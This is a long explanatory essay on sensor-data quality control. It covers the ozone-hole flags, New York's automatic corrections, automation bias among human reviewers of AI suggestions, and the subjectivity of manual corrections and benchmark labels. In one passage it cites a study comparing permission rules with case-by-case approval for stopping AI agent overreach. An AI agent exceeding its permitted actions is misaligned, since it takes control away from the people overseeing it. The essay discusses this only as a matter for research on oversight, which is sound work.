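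Shanklin wrote a draft in November 1984, and the team sent its paper to *Nature* around Christmas, within weeks of NASA's abstract. The journal published it in May 1985 as *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably while the air circulation had apparently not changed. They proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to rising chlorine. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

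### Whether anyone looked at the flags

The British scientists remember NASA's part differently. In the National Library of Scotland essay, Shanklin says the Americans missed the hole partly because they had not looked at the data their quality control was rejecting. Farman made the same complaint in an oral history, which a reader quotes in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's article. He recalled that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody had set it up to report the total, but he accepted that NASA had kept the values.

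The title of the December 1984 abstract refers to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984, so someone at NASA had examined the readings months before the British paper came out. There is less support for Bhartia and McPeters's claim that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. That claim rests on the memories of people who had been criticised for missing the hole, but Farman and Shanklin could not see what the NASA team was doing.

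Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist who had often repeated the popular version, now blames poor communication between research groups more than overconfidence in algorithms. The surviving letters support this view. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre at Wallops Island to report values of around 200 units at Halley and ask whether satellite data confirmed them. Wallops measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets, while another NASA centre, Goddard, handled the satellite data. Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that anyone passed the question on. Goddard could not have answered in 1983 anyway, because it had not yet processed that spring's data. But if it had kept a note of the letter, the team would have had a second ground station to consult in June 1984, when the South Pole figures seemed to contradict the satellite data.

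### Clusters and second instruments

The low readings covered a whole region, which ruled out random errors as the cause. If one reading in a thousand is bad, independently of the others, the chance that ten particular neighbours are all bad is 1 in 10³⁰. A shared cause, however, could produce low values across a continent. McPeters noted that noise affected TOMS more when the sun was low, as it is over Antarctica in early October. A cluster there could therefore mean either that ozone had been lost or that the instrument worked badly near the pole.

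Normal readings from the rest of the world made a general failure less likely. The maps in the Prague presentation provided stronger evidence. Two showed Antarctica on 3 October, four years apart, and only the later one had a deep hole. The sun is at almost the same height on the same date each year, so a low sun could not explain the difference. The hole had also changed shape since 1 October and reached the tip of South America, whereas an error from the sun's angle would have stayed at much the same latitude.

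The South Pole comparison misled the team because it depended on a single station. Two instruments of different design that agree on a surprising value are unlikely to share the same error, but a disagreement does not show which one is wrong, or whether both are. The team had good reason to trust the station because of its record, and its reading of 300 units also looked normal. But the normal reading should have counted for less, since the team was trying to find out whether ozone was still normal. Japanese scientists had also measured unusually low ozone from their Syowa station in 1982. Those data could have helped, but few people noticed them when they appeared in 1984.

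Neighbouring river gauges can confirm one another in the same way, as the two on the St. Johns River did. But if six gauges in one basin use the same data link or have just received the same software update, one fault could explain flags at all six.

### What a flag preserves

Because NASA had kept the original measurements, the team could recalculate the flagged totals. Bhartia and McPeters describe a temporary fix in which the team extended the standard profiles downwards in a straight line from those with totals of 200 and 250 units. For a total of T units, the amount of ozone at each height is

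P(T) = P₂₀₀ + (T − 200)/50 × (P₂₅₀ − P₂₀₀)

where P₂₀₀ and P₂₅₀ are the amounts at that height in the two existing profiles. Suppose a layer of air holds 40 units in the 200-unit profile and 55 in the 250-unit profile. In a 150-unit profile, it would hold 25. The new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but later maps made with better profiles showed that the errors in the totals were not large. NASA's full paper on the decline, published in August 1986, used data reprocessed with additional low-ozone profiles.

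The recalculation required the original light measurements, because the ozone total alone is not enough to correct an error from an unsuitable profile. Similarly, a river agency has to keep its original stage readings as well as the discharge calculated from them, so that it can apply a better rating curve later.

Even if the raw values are kept, averages that leave out flagged readings can mislead. Suppose seven of ten readings over Antarctica are 170 units and three are 260. The true average is 197, but if the software excludes everything below 180, the average is 260 and the hole disappears. Farman suggested reporting how much data the software had set aside. This would deal with the problem with little effort, because a reader who saw "260 units, 70 per cent of readings excluded" would know to ask why so many had been left out.

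Replacing the values would have been riskier than flagging them. If the software had replaced every total below 180 with 200, the lowest total in its standard profiles, the maps would have shown low but believable ozone. Nobody would have seen a jump in flags unless the software had also logged each change. HydroGEM's mistaken corrections at dams could hide real gate operations in the same way if they went straight into the record.

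A flag also has to reach a reviewer in time. The October 1983 data went unprocessed for eight months, which delayed a scientific discovery, but a flood forecaster may need an answer within minutes. The NASA team could not have examined about 137,000 measurements a day by hand, and a rise in the number of flags drew its attention. An agency could automate that step by alerting staff whenever the share of flagged readings in a basin rises sharply. This would work poorly for a flash flood on a small river with one gauge, because a few flags would hardly change the basin's total. There, the software would need to send even a single extremely high reading to the duty forecaster at once, with the original value visible.

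## HydroCorrect: from suggested to automatic corrections

NASA's software only flagged the low ozone readings, so the team could recalculate them later. New York City's water supply uses HydroCorrect, which also replaces suspect readings, in some cases without human approval. HydroCorrect is part of Aquarius, a data system that many water agencies use. Aquatic Informatics launched HydroCorrect in June 2023 as a machine-learning tool that would suggest corrections, so that the user "always stays in control", according to WaterWorld's *Aquatic Informatics launches automated data validation tool* (2023).

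The main public account of the city's pilot is WaterWorld's *New York improves water data quality with new machine learning technology* (2024). Its author, Nicole Nally, is a regional manager at Aquatic Informatics, so the figures come from the company that sells the tool.

### The pilot in New York

The city's Department of Environmental Protection collects sensor data from 445 locations every five minutes. Some locations have several sensors, so the total is more than 128,000 readings a day. Before the pilot, the department received more alerts than its staff could handle. Staff needed 5 to 20 minutes for each time series (the run of readings from one sensor) to decide whether an alert was a real problem or bad data.

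The pilot began with 11 time series, including two from sites with faulty sensors. Readings at the Shandaken Tunnel Portal, where the city diverts water, spiked every two or three hours, and those at the Rondout Effluent Chamber kept flatlining. Staff worked with the vendor to set rules for Shandaken, and at first HydroCorrect only suggested corrections based on them. Within two months the staff trusted the software enough to let it correct the data automatically. Four months after the first phase, the department added 200 series from 60 more sites, and soon afterwards turned HydroCorrect on for all its data. The department expects to have about 1,000 series in the system and wants 90 per cent of the data to need no human correction.

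At Shandaken's rate, two months would have produced 480 to 720 spikes. If staff checked every suggestion and all were right, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 0.6 per cent. That would be good evidence about one broken sensor, but the two months may have included few storms, in which case staff learned little about how the correction rule handles a real surge in the tunnel. Nally does not report how many suggestions staff checked or rejected.

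At Rondout, HydroCorrect removes the flat stretches and draws a smooth line between the readings on either side. Reservoirs are nearly always rising or falling, so the department applied one flatline rule to all of them. The rule needs a sensible time limit because a working sensor can also repeat a value. If a reservoir falls by 0.1 foot a day and the sensor reports to the nearest 0.01 foot, the same value will appear about 29 times in a row. The new line can also hide real events. If the water rose by a foot during the fault and fell back before the sensor recovered, the record would show no rise. HydroCorrect also can't draw the line until the sensor recovers, so the correction is more useful for the historical record than for live data.

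Nally presents automatic correction partly as a way to help staff who know a sensor is faulty but have to wait for a new one. The corrected values are still estimates, though, and a smooth record may make replacing the sensor seem less urgent.

At the start of the pilot, staff spent three to four hours a week on a handful of data sets. They now spend 20 to 30 minutes, a fall of 83 to 92 per cent. The earlier figure comes from the period when they were setting the rules, which probably took longer than ordinary review, and the two figures may not cover the same number of data sets. Nally says the software removed more of the bad data than the 50 to 75 per cent the department had hoped for, but she doesn't explain how the bad data was counted or how many good readings the software also removed.

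Meeting the 90 per cent goal would still leave a lot of work. If the goal means that 900 of the 1,000 series need no attention, checking the other 100 once, at 5 to 20 minutes each, would take 8 to 33 hours.

### The jump from 0.5 to 17 NTU

In one case, staff phoned the water quality department to decide whether to accept HydroCorrect's suggested corrections. Turbidity, the cloudiness of water, had jumped on a diversion line from 0.5 to 17 nephelometric turbidity units (NTU), which measure how much light the particles in the water scatter. Staff treat anything above about 2 NTU as a possible problem. Temperature and pH had also spiked. Staff asked whether anyone was working on the line, learned that maintenance was under way, and accepted the corrections.

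The deciding fact was that a crew was at work, which the sensor data did not show. A storm can also make water cloudy and change its temperature and pH, so the three readings together could not rule out a real event. Mistakes could have serious consequences because the city's Catskill/Delaware system is one of the largest unfiltered water supplies in the world.

Automatic correction would probably have produced the same record, since the suggested values were acceptable, but staff would have had less reason to phone. If the water had really been cloudy, the software could have replaced the reading of 17 with a value near 0.5, and the record would have shown clear water. Nally does not describe how staff had set the rules, which would determine whether they still received an alert.

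Nally writes that HydroCorrect will learn from the episode, so that next time it can alert staff to the pattern and they can decide quickly. But suppose that nine in ten such joint spikes come from maintenance. A rule that corrected all of them would be right in 90 per cent of cases but would erase every real event among them. If checking each spike takes a ten-minute phone call, staff would spend an average of 100 minutes on calls for each real event they found. The calls are worth making unless missing a real event does less harm than losing that much staff time.

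The department could avoid much of this risk by separating the alarm from the correction. The software would alert staff whenever the raw reading exceeded the 2 NTU limit, even if it then corrected that reading in the record. Maintenance crews could also log their work before starting it, so that the software could look up the cause.

The reading of 17 may also not have been an error. If the work stirred up sediment, the sensor may have correctly measured cloudy water at that spot, and the reading was misleading only as a description of the city's supply. An engineer studying how maintenance affects the line would keep it.

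Negative flow readings in a couple of lines raised a similar problem. They could mean that water was running backwards or not flowing at all. If there was no flow, Nally says, staff can set a rule that changes all negative readings to zero. That would stop the constant alerts, but it would also hide a real reversal later.

### Machine learning or rules

USGS is also preparing to test HydroCorrect. It demonstrated the tool at a workshop in July 2026 and invited staff to join a pilot group. The session description, USGS's *HydroCorrect* (2026), says the tool finds and corrects anomalies using "rate of change, threshold, and flatline rules". The IOOS manual includes the same kinds of test. No results from the pilot had appeared by early December 2026.

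In a sales presentation, *A New Standard for Water Data QA/QC*, Ferrell and Jurenka describe a "recommendation engine" that analyses past data and suggests rules, which users accept or reject. If this description and the USGS one are both complete, the "machine learning" label refers to how the software chooses rules, and ordinary rules then make the corrections. Nally implies that the software also learns from individual events, but doesn't explain how.

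Rules are easier to oversee than a neural network such as HydroGEM. Anyone can read a rule that removes every rise of more than 5 NTU in five minutes and see that it would have removed the 17. But accepting a rule is a bigger decision than accepting one correction. On a series with a reading every five minutes, a rule covers about 105,000 readings a year, including those from floods that nobody had in mind when they accepted it.

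An experiment with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, suggests that people find it hard to write such rules well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions case by case with people who set permission rules in advance. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's unwanted behaviour than case-by-case approval did. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points, because only 16 people wrote rules. Controlling an agent is also only loosely similar to correcting a river record.

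An older USGS program also automates corrections, but it has better evidence for each one than a flatline rule does, because staff physically check the sensors. USGS's *Automated Correction Loader (ACL)* describes how the program calculates fouling and drift errors in water-quality sensors from data that staff record on site visits. For example, if a sensor reads 12 units just before cleaning and 10 just after, fouling has probably added 2 units. The program compares the errors with written criteria, loads the corrections and emails the user.

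Still, the demand for faster tools is understandable. The agency collects more than 6,000 continuous water-quality data sets at over 2,500 sites, according to the USGS workshop programme (2026). At New York's rate of 5 to 20 minutes per data set, going through them all once would take 500 to 2,000 hours.

### How people respond to suggestions

As long as HydroCorrect only makes suggestions, its safety depends on the people who accept or reject them. In the experiment closest to this kind of review, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors in some. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had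 a wrong value.

Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like misspellings, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of those in which the value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Sensor reviewers may well have the same difficulty, because they can easily see a bad correction to a spike on a graph but need to know the river to notice a wrong correction for ice.

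Half the workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. As Beck and colleagues had predicted, this extra work made them reject fewer values and miss more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other workers (68 against 66 per cent), though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

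A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, but workers who liked AI and automation missed more errors. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how much harm the suggestions did. Unlike in sensor review, the workers were not experts, and more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Reviewers of a tool that is nearly always right might be less alert.

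Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested experts on a task with a numerical answer. They asked 28 trained pathologists and other pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. One common measure of how far people move towards advice is

w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose a hydrographer at the invented gauge estimates the discharge correctly at 262 cubic feet per second, sees a suggestion of 280 and settles on 271. The weight is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5, and the final value is about 3 per cent too high.

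In the experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced people relied on the AI less. On average, estimates still improved with the AI, although some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone worked alone first.

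The evidence on whether expertise protects people from automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. In all four of the latter, experts did tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. But an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found a very large effect among 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

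The first ten suggestions in that experiment were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A reviewer who has watched HydroCorrect perform well for two months is in a similar position, though the tool would presumably fail less often. But in Beck's experiment, three correct suggestions at the start made no difference, perhaps because three are too few.

How hard a suggestion is to check probably matters as much as the reviewer's expertise. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. At New York's diversion line, one phone call was enough to check. A slow drift might need a site visit to confirm, so reviewers are more likely to accept a suggested correction for it without checking.

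People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The study defined automation bias as following incorrect advice and found it at rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent in the two samples. In both, participants were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. An agency that worries only about automation bias could therefore end up with reviewers who discard good corrections.

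Sometimes staff should wait before judging a reading. New York's staff did not know what had caused the turbidity spike, so they asked. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, and that paying them for accuracy did not restore their willingness to do so. The participants were not checking sensors, but the finding suggests that a screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons is badly designed, and a third button could hold the reading while staff look into it.

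### A project where reviewers changed most of the output

In some settings, reviewers do often change or reject an AI's output. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to extract data from 577 papers on the heat that human activity releases in cities. They then reviewed the output and endorsed, modified or rejected each section. Of the 959 decisions they recorded, 627 (65 per cent) were "modify" or "reject".

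These reviewers had good reason to be careful, because they were specialists who would publish the results under their own names. They could also check the model's output against each paper's full text, which appeared beside it. A person reviewing a turbidity series has no such text, and the evidence needed to settle a case may be in another department.

However, the 65 per cent is not the model's error rate, because the team tightened its definition of valid evidence during the work and reviewers could reject output that had met an earlier definition. The reviewers also used their decisions to improve the instructions, then ran the model again on the affected papers. A water agency could similarly fix a bad rule and rerun it on the affected data if it had kept the raw readings.

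### Making the review count

The most direct protection against a misleading suggestion is to have reviewers mark the graph before they see the suggestion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends recording this first judgement and tracking how often it differs from the machine's. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding the advice or making people commit to an answer first reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than giving them explanations. But three measures of this kind failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

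Judging first also uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. An agency could limit this step to a random sample and to readings that might trigger a warning.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For a suspicious turbidity reading, a link to the maintenance log would probably help more than an explanation of which rule flagged it.

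Agencies can also require a reason for each decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance, though the most effective measures tended to be the most frustrating. Beck's results suggest that accepting a suggestion should take as much effort as rejecting it. If only a rejection needs a reason, tired reviewers will probably accept more. Beck and colleagues also propose having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrected values.

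A simple warning may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 paper, reports three experiments, with 616 participants in total, in which a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The participants classified artificial tissue samples, so it is uncertain whether a warning would still work on staff who had seen it every morning for a year.

Planted test cases measure whether reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers harmless but clearly wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect. In sensor review, these would be bad corrections that the software would never write to the record. They should include subtle errors, since Beck's workers did well on typing mistakes and badly on errors of meaning. Small tests give only rough results. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors,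 the true catch rate could be from about 70 to 97 per cent.

Acceptance rates need no extra work from reviewers, but they are harder to interpret. If 5 per cent of suggestions are wrong and a reviewer accepts 100 in a row, the chance that all 100 were right is only 0.6 per cent, so the reviewer has almost certainly accepted an error. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts it, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". In practice, that reviewer's series are already being corrected automatically, even if HydroCorrect is set only to suggest corrections.

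Beyond such extreme cases, a high acceptance rate can mean either a good tool or a careless reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users of AI agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Review time is also an imperfect guide, since Beck's workers spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. An agency therefore needs the planted cases, or a second review of a sample, to interpret acceptance rates and review times.

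### Granting and withdrawing automatic correction

Nally gives only one condition for switching a series to automatic correction, which is that staff are confident that HydroCorrect can tell good data from bad. The evidence above supports a stricter test, applied to one kind of fault at one site at a time:

| | To start automatic correction | To return to suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Staff know why the fault occurs | Someone repairs or replaces the sensor |
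| Test record | Staff have checked 300 suggestions and found no errors | An audit finds a wrong correction or several doubtful ones |
| Conditions | The test period included storms and maintenance | The site changes, for example through new works upstream |
| Number of corrections | Staff know the usual weekly number | The number rises or falls sharply |
| Consequences | Readings above a safety limit still go to a person | Someone starts to use the series for warnings |

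The figure of 300 comes from the rule of three, as in the audit of HydroGEM's clean tier. Shandaken's spikes would have produced 300 suggestions in about a month. A fault that occurs two or three times a week would take roughly two to three years to produce as many, so a person should continue to handle rare faults, which is easy at a few a week.

A correction rule should end when the sensor is repaired or replaced, because the rule was designed for the old sensor. Shandaken had roughly 70 spikes a week. If a new sensor there worked properly and the rule still made dozens of corrections a week, the rule would be altering good data.

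Li and colleagues' project shows why doubtful cases should count in an audit. Their model had screened abstracts and rejected most of them, and the team checked a sample of those rejections. The 90 high-confidence rejections in the sample were all correct. Nine of the 60 medium-confidence rejections looked doubtful, but the full texts showed that none of the nine papers was relevant. The team still reviewed all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and recovered 12 relevant papers. It would have missed them if it had waited for a confirmed error in the sample before reviewing the rest.

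If an agency withdrew a rule, staff would also need to find every correction the rule had made since the problem began, restore the raw readings and review them again. In New York, with a reading every five minutes, a rule that had been wrong for a month would have processed about 8,600 readings in each series it covered.

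## The Utah experiment: many people correcting the same data

New York's staff could explain a turbidity spike with one phone call, but for many corrections nobody can look up the right answer. Whether an audit counts such a correction as wrong may depend on who does the audit. *Assessing Subjectivity in Environmental Sensor Data Post Processing via a Controlled Experiment* (Jones, Horsburgh and Eiriksson, 2018) measured how much people differ by comparing the records that 28 people produced when they corrected the same year of raw readings from a river in northern Utah.

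The readings came from one instrument in the Logan River, which recorded water temperature, pH and specific conductance every 15 minutes throughout 2014. Specific conductance is a measure of how well water carries electricity, which depends on the salts dissolved in it, and is given here in microsiemens per centimetre (µS/cm). Technicians visited the site once or twice a month to clean the sensors, check them against solutions of known value and recalibrate them if necessary.

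Thirteen participants were technicians, data managers, faculty and students who regularly corrected sensor data. The other 15 were novices, mostly undergraduates on a summer research programme. The researchers gave both groups the same field notes, guidelines and editing software, but declined to tell them which corrections to make. The experienced group worked in their own offices and took a median of four hours. The novices had a half-hour demonstration and about three hours in a computer lab, which was too little for most of them to finish. All 15 finished correcting the temperature data, but only ten finished pH and three finished conductance.

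### How far the records differed

The detailed results therefore cover the 13 experienced participants:

| | Temperature | pH | Specific conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's stated accuracy | ±0.01 °C | ±0.1 | ±2 µS/cm |
| Readings on which all 13 agreed | 97.5% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Different values per reading, on average | 1.03 | 4.68 | 3.51 |
| Largest group in agreement, on average | 12.9 people | 7.4 people | 8.4 people |
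| Readings where the spread was within the stated accuracy | 99.4% | 60.9% | 17.9% |

Many of the disagreements about pH were trivial, because the researchers compared values to the nearest 0.01, ten times finer than the sensor's accuracy. The disagreements about conductance were more serious, with the highest and lowest of the 13 values more than 2 µS/cm apart for 82 per cent of readings.

The spread is a harsh measure, though, because one person's mistake can determine it. One experienced participant started every drift correction on 1 January instead of at the previous calibration. Another shifted a pH record by −3, while the others' shifts averaged −0.23, and had probably meant to type −0.3. The manufacturer's stated accuracy also applies to a freshly calibrated sensor in a laboratory, and a sensor that has spent two weeks in a river is probably less accurate.

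The disagreements had little effect on most annual figures. Mean conductance ranged from 430 to 439 µS/cm, a difference of about 2 per cent, and median pH from 8.14 to 8.16. Jones and colleagues consider differences of this size negligible for many purposes. The extremes were less reliable, with the lowest pH of the year ranging from 5.09 to 7.63 depending on who had corrected the record.

### Why experienced people varied more

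The experienced participants' records varied more than the novices' and departed further from the raw data. The researchers had expected the experienced participants to agree with one another more closely than the novices did. Jones and colleagues attribute the result to the novices' reluctance to change anything. All the experienced participants corrected for drift, but only a few novices did.

The novices' agreement therefore does not show that they corrected the data well. If 15 people all leave a drifting sensor's readings uncorrected, their records will match but all be wrong.

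The small number of novices who finished also makes the groups hard to compare. If people's values are evenly spread over some interval, three people's values will span half of it on average, and 13 people's about 86 per cent. So the three novices who finished conductance would have shown a smaller spread even if they had been just as variable. This doesn't affect the other part of the finding, that experienced people changed the raw data more.

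### One drift correction worked by hand

The temperature sensor needed no regular calibration, and people agreed about it almost completely. The pH and conductance sensors drift, so their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. A linear drift correction removes the jump by assuming that the error grew steadily from one calibration to the next:

corrected value = raw value + D × (t − t₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

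Here t is the time of the reading, t₀ and t₁ are the times of the previous and new calibrations, and D is the offset applied to the last reading before the new calibration.

At the calibration on 3 June 2014, nine of the 13 experienced participants applied a drift correction to conductance, with offsets from −5.4 to −7.62 µS/cm. Suppose the previous calibration was 14 days earlier and the raw readings had risen steadily from 440 to 446 µS/cm. After calibration, the sensor goes back in the water and reads 440.6, then 438.4 a quarter of an hour later. Because sensors need time to settle, the technician has to decide which of these is the first valid reading. Choosing 440.6 gives an offset of −5.4, and choosing 438.4 gives −7.62 (before rounding).

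| Days since previous calibration | Raw | Offset −5.4 | Offset −7.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440.0 | 440.0 | 440.0 |
| 7 | 443.0 | 440.3 | 439.2 |
| 14 | 446.0 | 440.6 | 438.4 |

Both choices are defensible, but conductance rises slightly in one record and falls in the other. If a permit set a limit of 440, the river would exceed it in the first record and comply in the second.

The two corrected records differ by more than 2 µS/cm only in the last day and a half, whereas an uncorrected record would differ from the −7.62 record by that much after less than four days. Whether to correct at all therefore matters more than the size of the offset, and people often disagreed about it. At a typical calibration, about half the experienced participants applied a drift correction, while others interpolated across the jump, blanked out a few readings or left the data alone. All 13 people chose a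 drift correction at one of the year's 28 calibrations and all rejected it at another, but they were divided at the other 26.

This is partly because the field notes did not include the sensor's readings just before and after each calibration, so most people probably judged the offset by eye. USGS staff record these readings for the agency's correction loader, so their corrections should differ less.

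The experiment also covered only one instrument at one site for one year, and its participants may have worked faster than they would have in their jobs. A later paper on the same river reports that correcting three to six months of a single series takes several days, yet the participants corrected three full-year series in a median of four hours. Nobody knew the river's true values, so the experiment could measure consistency but not accuracy.

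### pyhydroqc: forecasts and moving thresholds

*Toward automating post processing of aquatic sensor data* (Jones, Jones and Horsburgh, 2022) describes an early attempt to automate quality control. It introduces pyhydroqc, a free software package, and reports tests on 24 series from six sites in the Logan River area. Each series had more than 200,000 readings, which technicians had already checked and corrected. Checking and correcting the data took about half of one full-time technician's hours, plus help from assistants.

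The package starts with range and flatline rules, then uses a model to forecast each reading from earlier ones. The simplest model, ARIMA, is a formula that combines recent readings with recent forecast errors. The researchers compared it with four versions of a small neural network for sequences, called an LSTM.

A reading counts as anomalous when it is too far from its forecast, and the limit changes with river conditions. The software calculates the standard deviation of the forecast errors over a window of several hours and multiplies it by a constant. For conductance at one site, the constant was about 3.9 and the minimum limit was 4 µS/cm. If the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 2, the software would accept an error within 7.8 of their average. In a calm period with a standard deviation of 0.5, the calculation would give 1.95, so the minimum of 4 would apply.

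To replace a run of N bad readings, pyhydroqc makes one forecast forwards from the good data before the run and another backwards from the good data after it. It then blends them:

yₖ = Aₖ × (N − k)/(N + 1) + Bₖ × (k + 1)/(N + 1)

where A is the forward prediction, B is the backward one, and k counts the bad readings from 0. With three bad readings, the forward prediction gets a weight of three quarters at the first, a half at the second and a quarter at the third. If the forward forecast is 10 throughout and the backward one is 12, the replacements are 10.5, 11 and 11.5.

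Unlike a straight line, this method can reproduce a daily cycle across a gap of several days. The Logan River technicians interpolated only across gaps shorter than four hours and left longer ones blank. The blended values often looked plausible for temperature and pH, but some corrections for dissolved oxygen lost the daily pattern. Jones and colleagues could not measure how accurate the corrections were because they had no reliable record for comparison.

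### What the detection scores mean

Jones and colleagues scored detection with F2, a variant of F1 that weights a missed fault four times as heavily as a false flag. ARIMA averaged 0.89 over the 24 series, the neural networks 0.77 to 0.83, and the rules alone 0.31. When a reading counted as anomalous if any method flagged it, the average rose to 0.91, although scores for individual series ranged from 0.50 to 0.995. The neural networks had little tuning, so these scores don't show that ARIMA is generally better.

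The scoring was generous because if the software flagged any part of a period that a technician had marked, every reading in the period counted as detected. If a technician marks 1,000 readings during a sensor failure and the software flags one of them, recall is 100 per cent under this rule but 0.1 per cent when counted reading by reading. One long malfunction contributed many of the 13,000 or so correct detections in the pH series at one site. These scores are therefore not comparable with HydroGEM's hour-by-hour results.

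The software was much worse at finding calibrations. At the one site where the researchers checked, a search for the repeated values that often follow a calibration found about a quarter of the calibrations, with many false alarms. A search for sudden shifts found about 40 per cent of them for pH and less than 10 per cent for conductance and dissolved oxygen. The worked example suggests that the software misses calibrations because the drift is so slow that a forecast from recent readings follows it, and because the jump of 5.4 to 7.6 at the end would fall within a tolerance of 7.8.

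Once a person supplied the calibration dates, however, the software chose offsets well. The researchers reviewed its choices for 100 calibrations and revised only six, and they preferred some of its offsets to the technician's. They could see the software's figure, which may have made them more willing to accept it. Even so, this division of work seems sensible, because the technician who visited the site already knows the date and the software applies one method to every offset.

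Jones and colleagues argue that automation improves consistency because computers are not subjective. The software does apply its thresholds uniformly, but the researchers chose those thresholds by trial and error, so they still reflect human judgement.

### When edits become labels

Some of the technicians' labels were doubtful. In one conductance series, a technician had marked a period in November 2018 when the raw data looked normal, and the software's failure to flag it counted as an error. In another, a technician had marked two peaks in December 2017 but not similar ones nearby, so flagging the others counted as an error. The technician may have known something the data did not show, but the researchers could not tell.

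In *Developing Testing Datasets for Benchmarking Automated QC Algorithm Performance*, Kahrizi and Horsburgh (2026) provide a newer test set from the same river, with 125 datasets from 2020 to 2024 covering five variables at five sites. They sort anomalies into eight types, including power failures, sensor malfunctions and low water. They label a reading as anomalous whenever the technician's corrected value differs from the raw one, and warn that these labels are "not independently verified sensor errors". On the project's web page, they also call manual quality control subjective.

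Under this labelling rule, a single decision can change many labels. The fourteen days in the worked example contain 1,344 readings. All of them stay normal if the technician leaves the data alone, but nearly all are labelled anomalous if the technician applies a drift correction, including early ones that changed by less than a hundredth of a unit. In the 2018 experiment, experienced people were split about evenly on whether to apply a drift correction.

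About 75 per cent of the 2024 readings in the benchmark's demonstration series are labelled anomalous, possibly because of drift corrections. Flagging every 2024 reading as anomalous would give an F1 of 0.86, so a detector would have to beat that score.

Ignoring small changes helps, but not enough. On the invented conductance record, the 1 per cent threshold that Ul Haq and colleagues used in their Canadian test would label the last two and a half days as faulty with the first technician's offset of −5.4, but nearly six days with the second's offset of −7.62. A model that flagged exactly the longer period would score an F1 of 1 against the second technician's labels and 0.59 against the first's.

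A much larger French study suggests that disagreement over flags can be greater still. Strohmenger, Sauquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the visual detection of non-natural records in streamflow time series*, had 43 people inspect daily flow records from 674 gauges, with two people for each record. After the team excluded 63 gauges, the periods marked by the two evaluators overlapped by 12 per cent on average. At that overlap, two evaluators who each marked 100 days would have about 21 in common. A model that marked exactly the same days as one evaluator would score an F1 of about 0.21 against the other.

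These evaluators were looking for anything unnatural, including the effects of dams. That is a broader and vaguer task than finding sensor faults, so their result can't be used as a benchmark for HydroGEM. It does show that a model's score means little without knowing how well two people would score against each other on the same task.

A model trained on one technician's edits will learn that person's habits, such as when they choose to correct a small drift. If the same technician's edits also form the test set, reproducing those habits will raise the model's score. A model that learned to apply the −3 pH offset would agree perfectly with the participant who typed it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets* (Aguilar Suarez and Beroza, 2025) reports a similar problem in seismology.

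Artificial faults like those in HydroGEM's training avoid this only in part, because someone still has to decide what a realistic fault looks like.

### Guidelines and second reviewers

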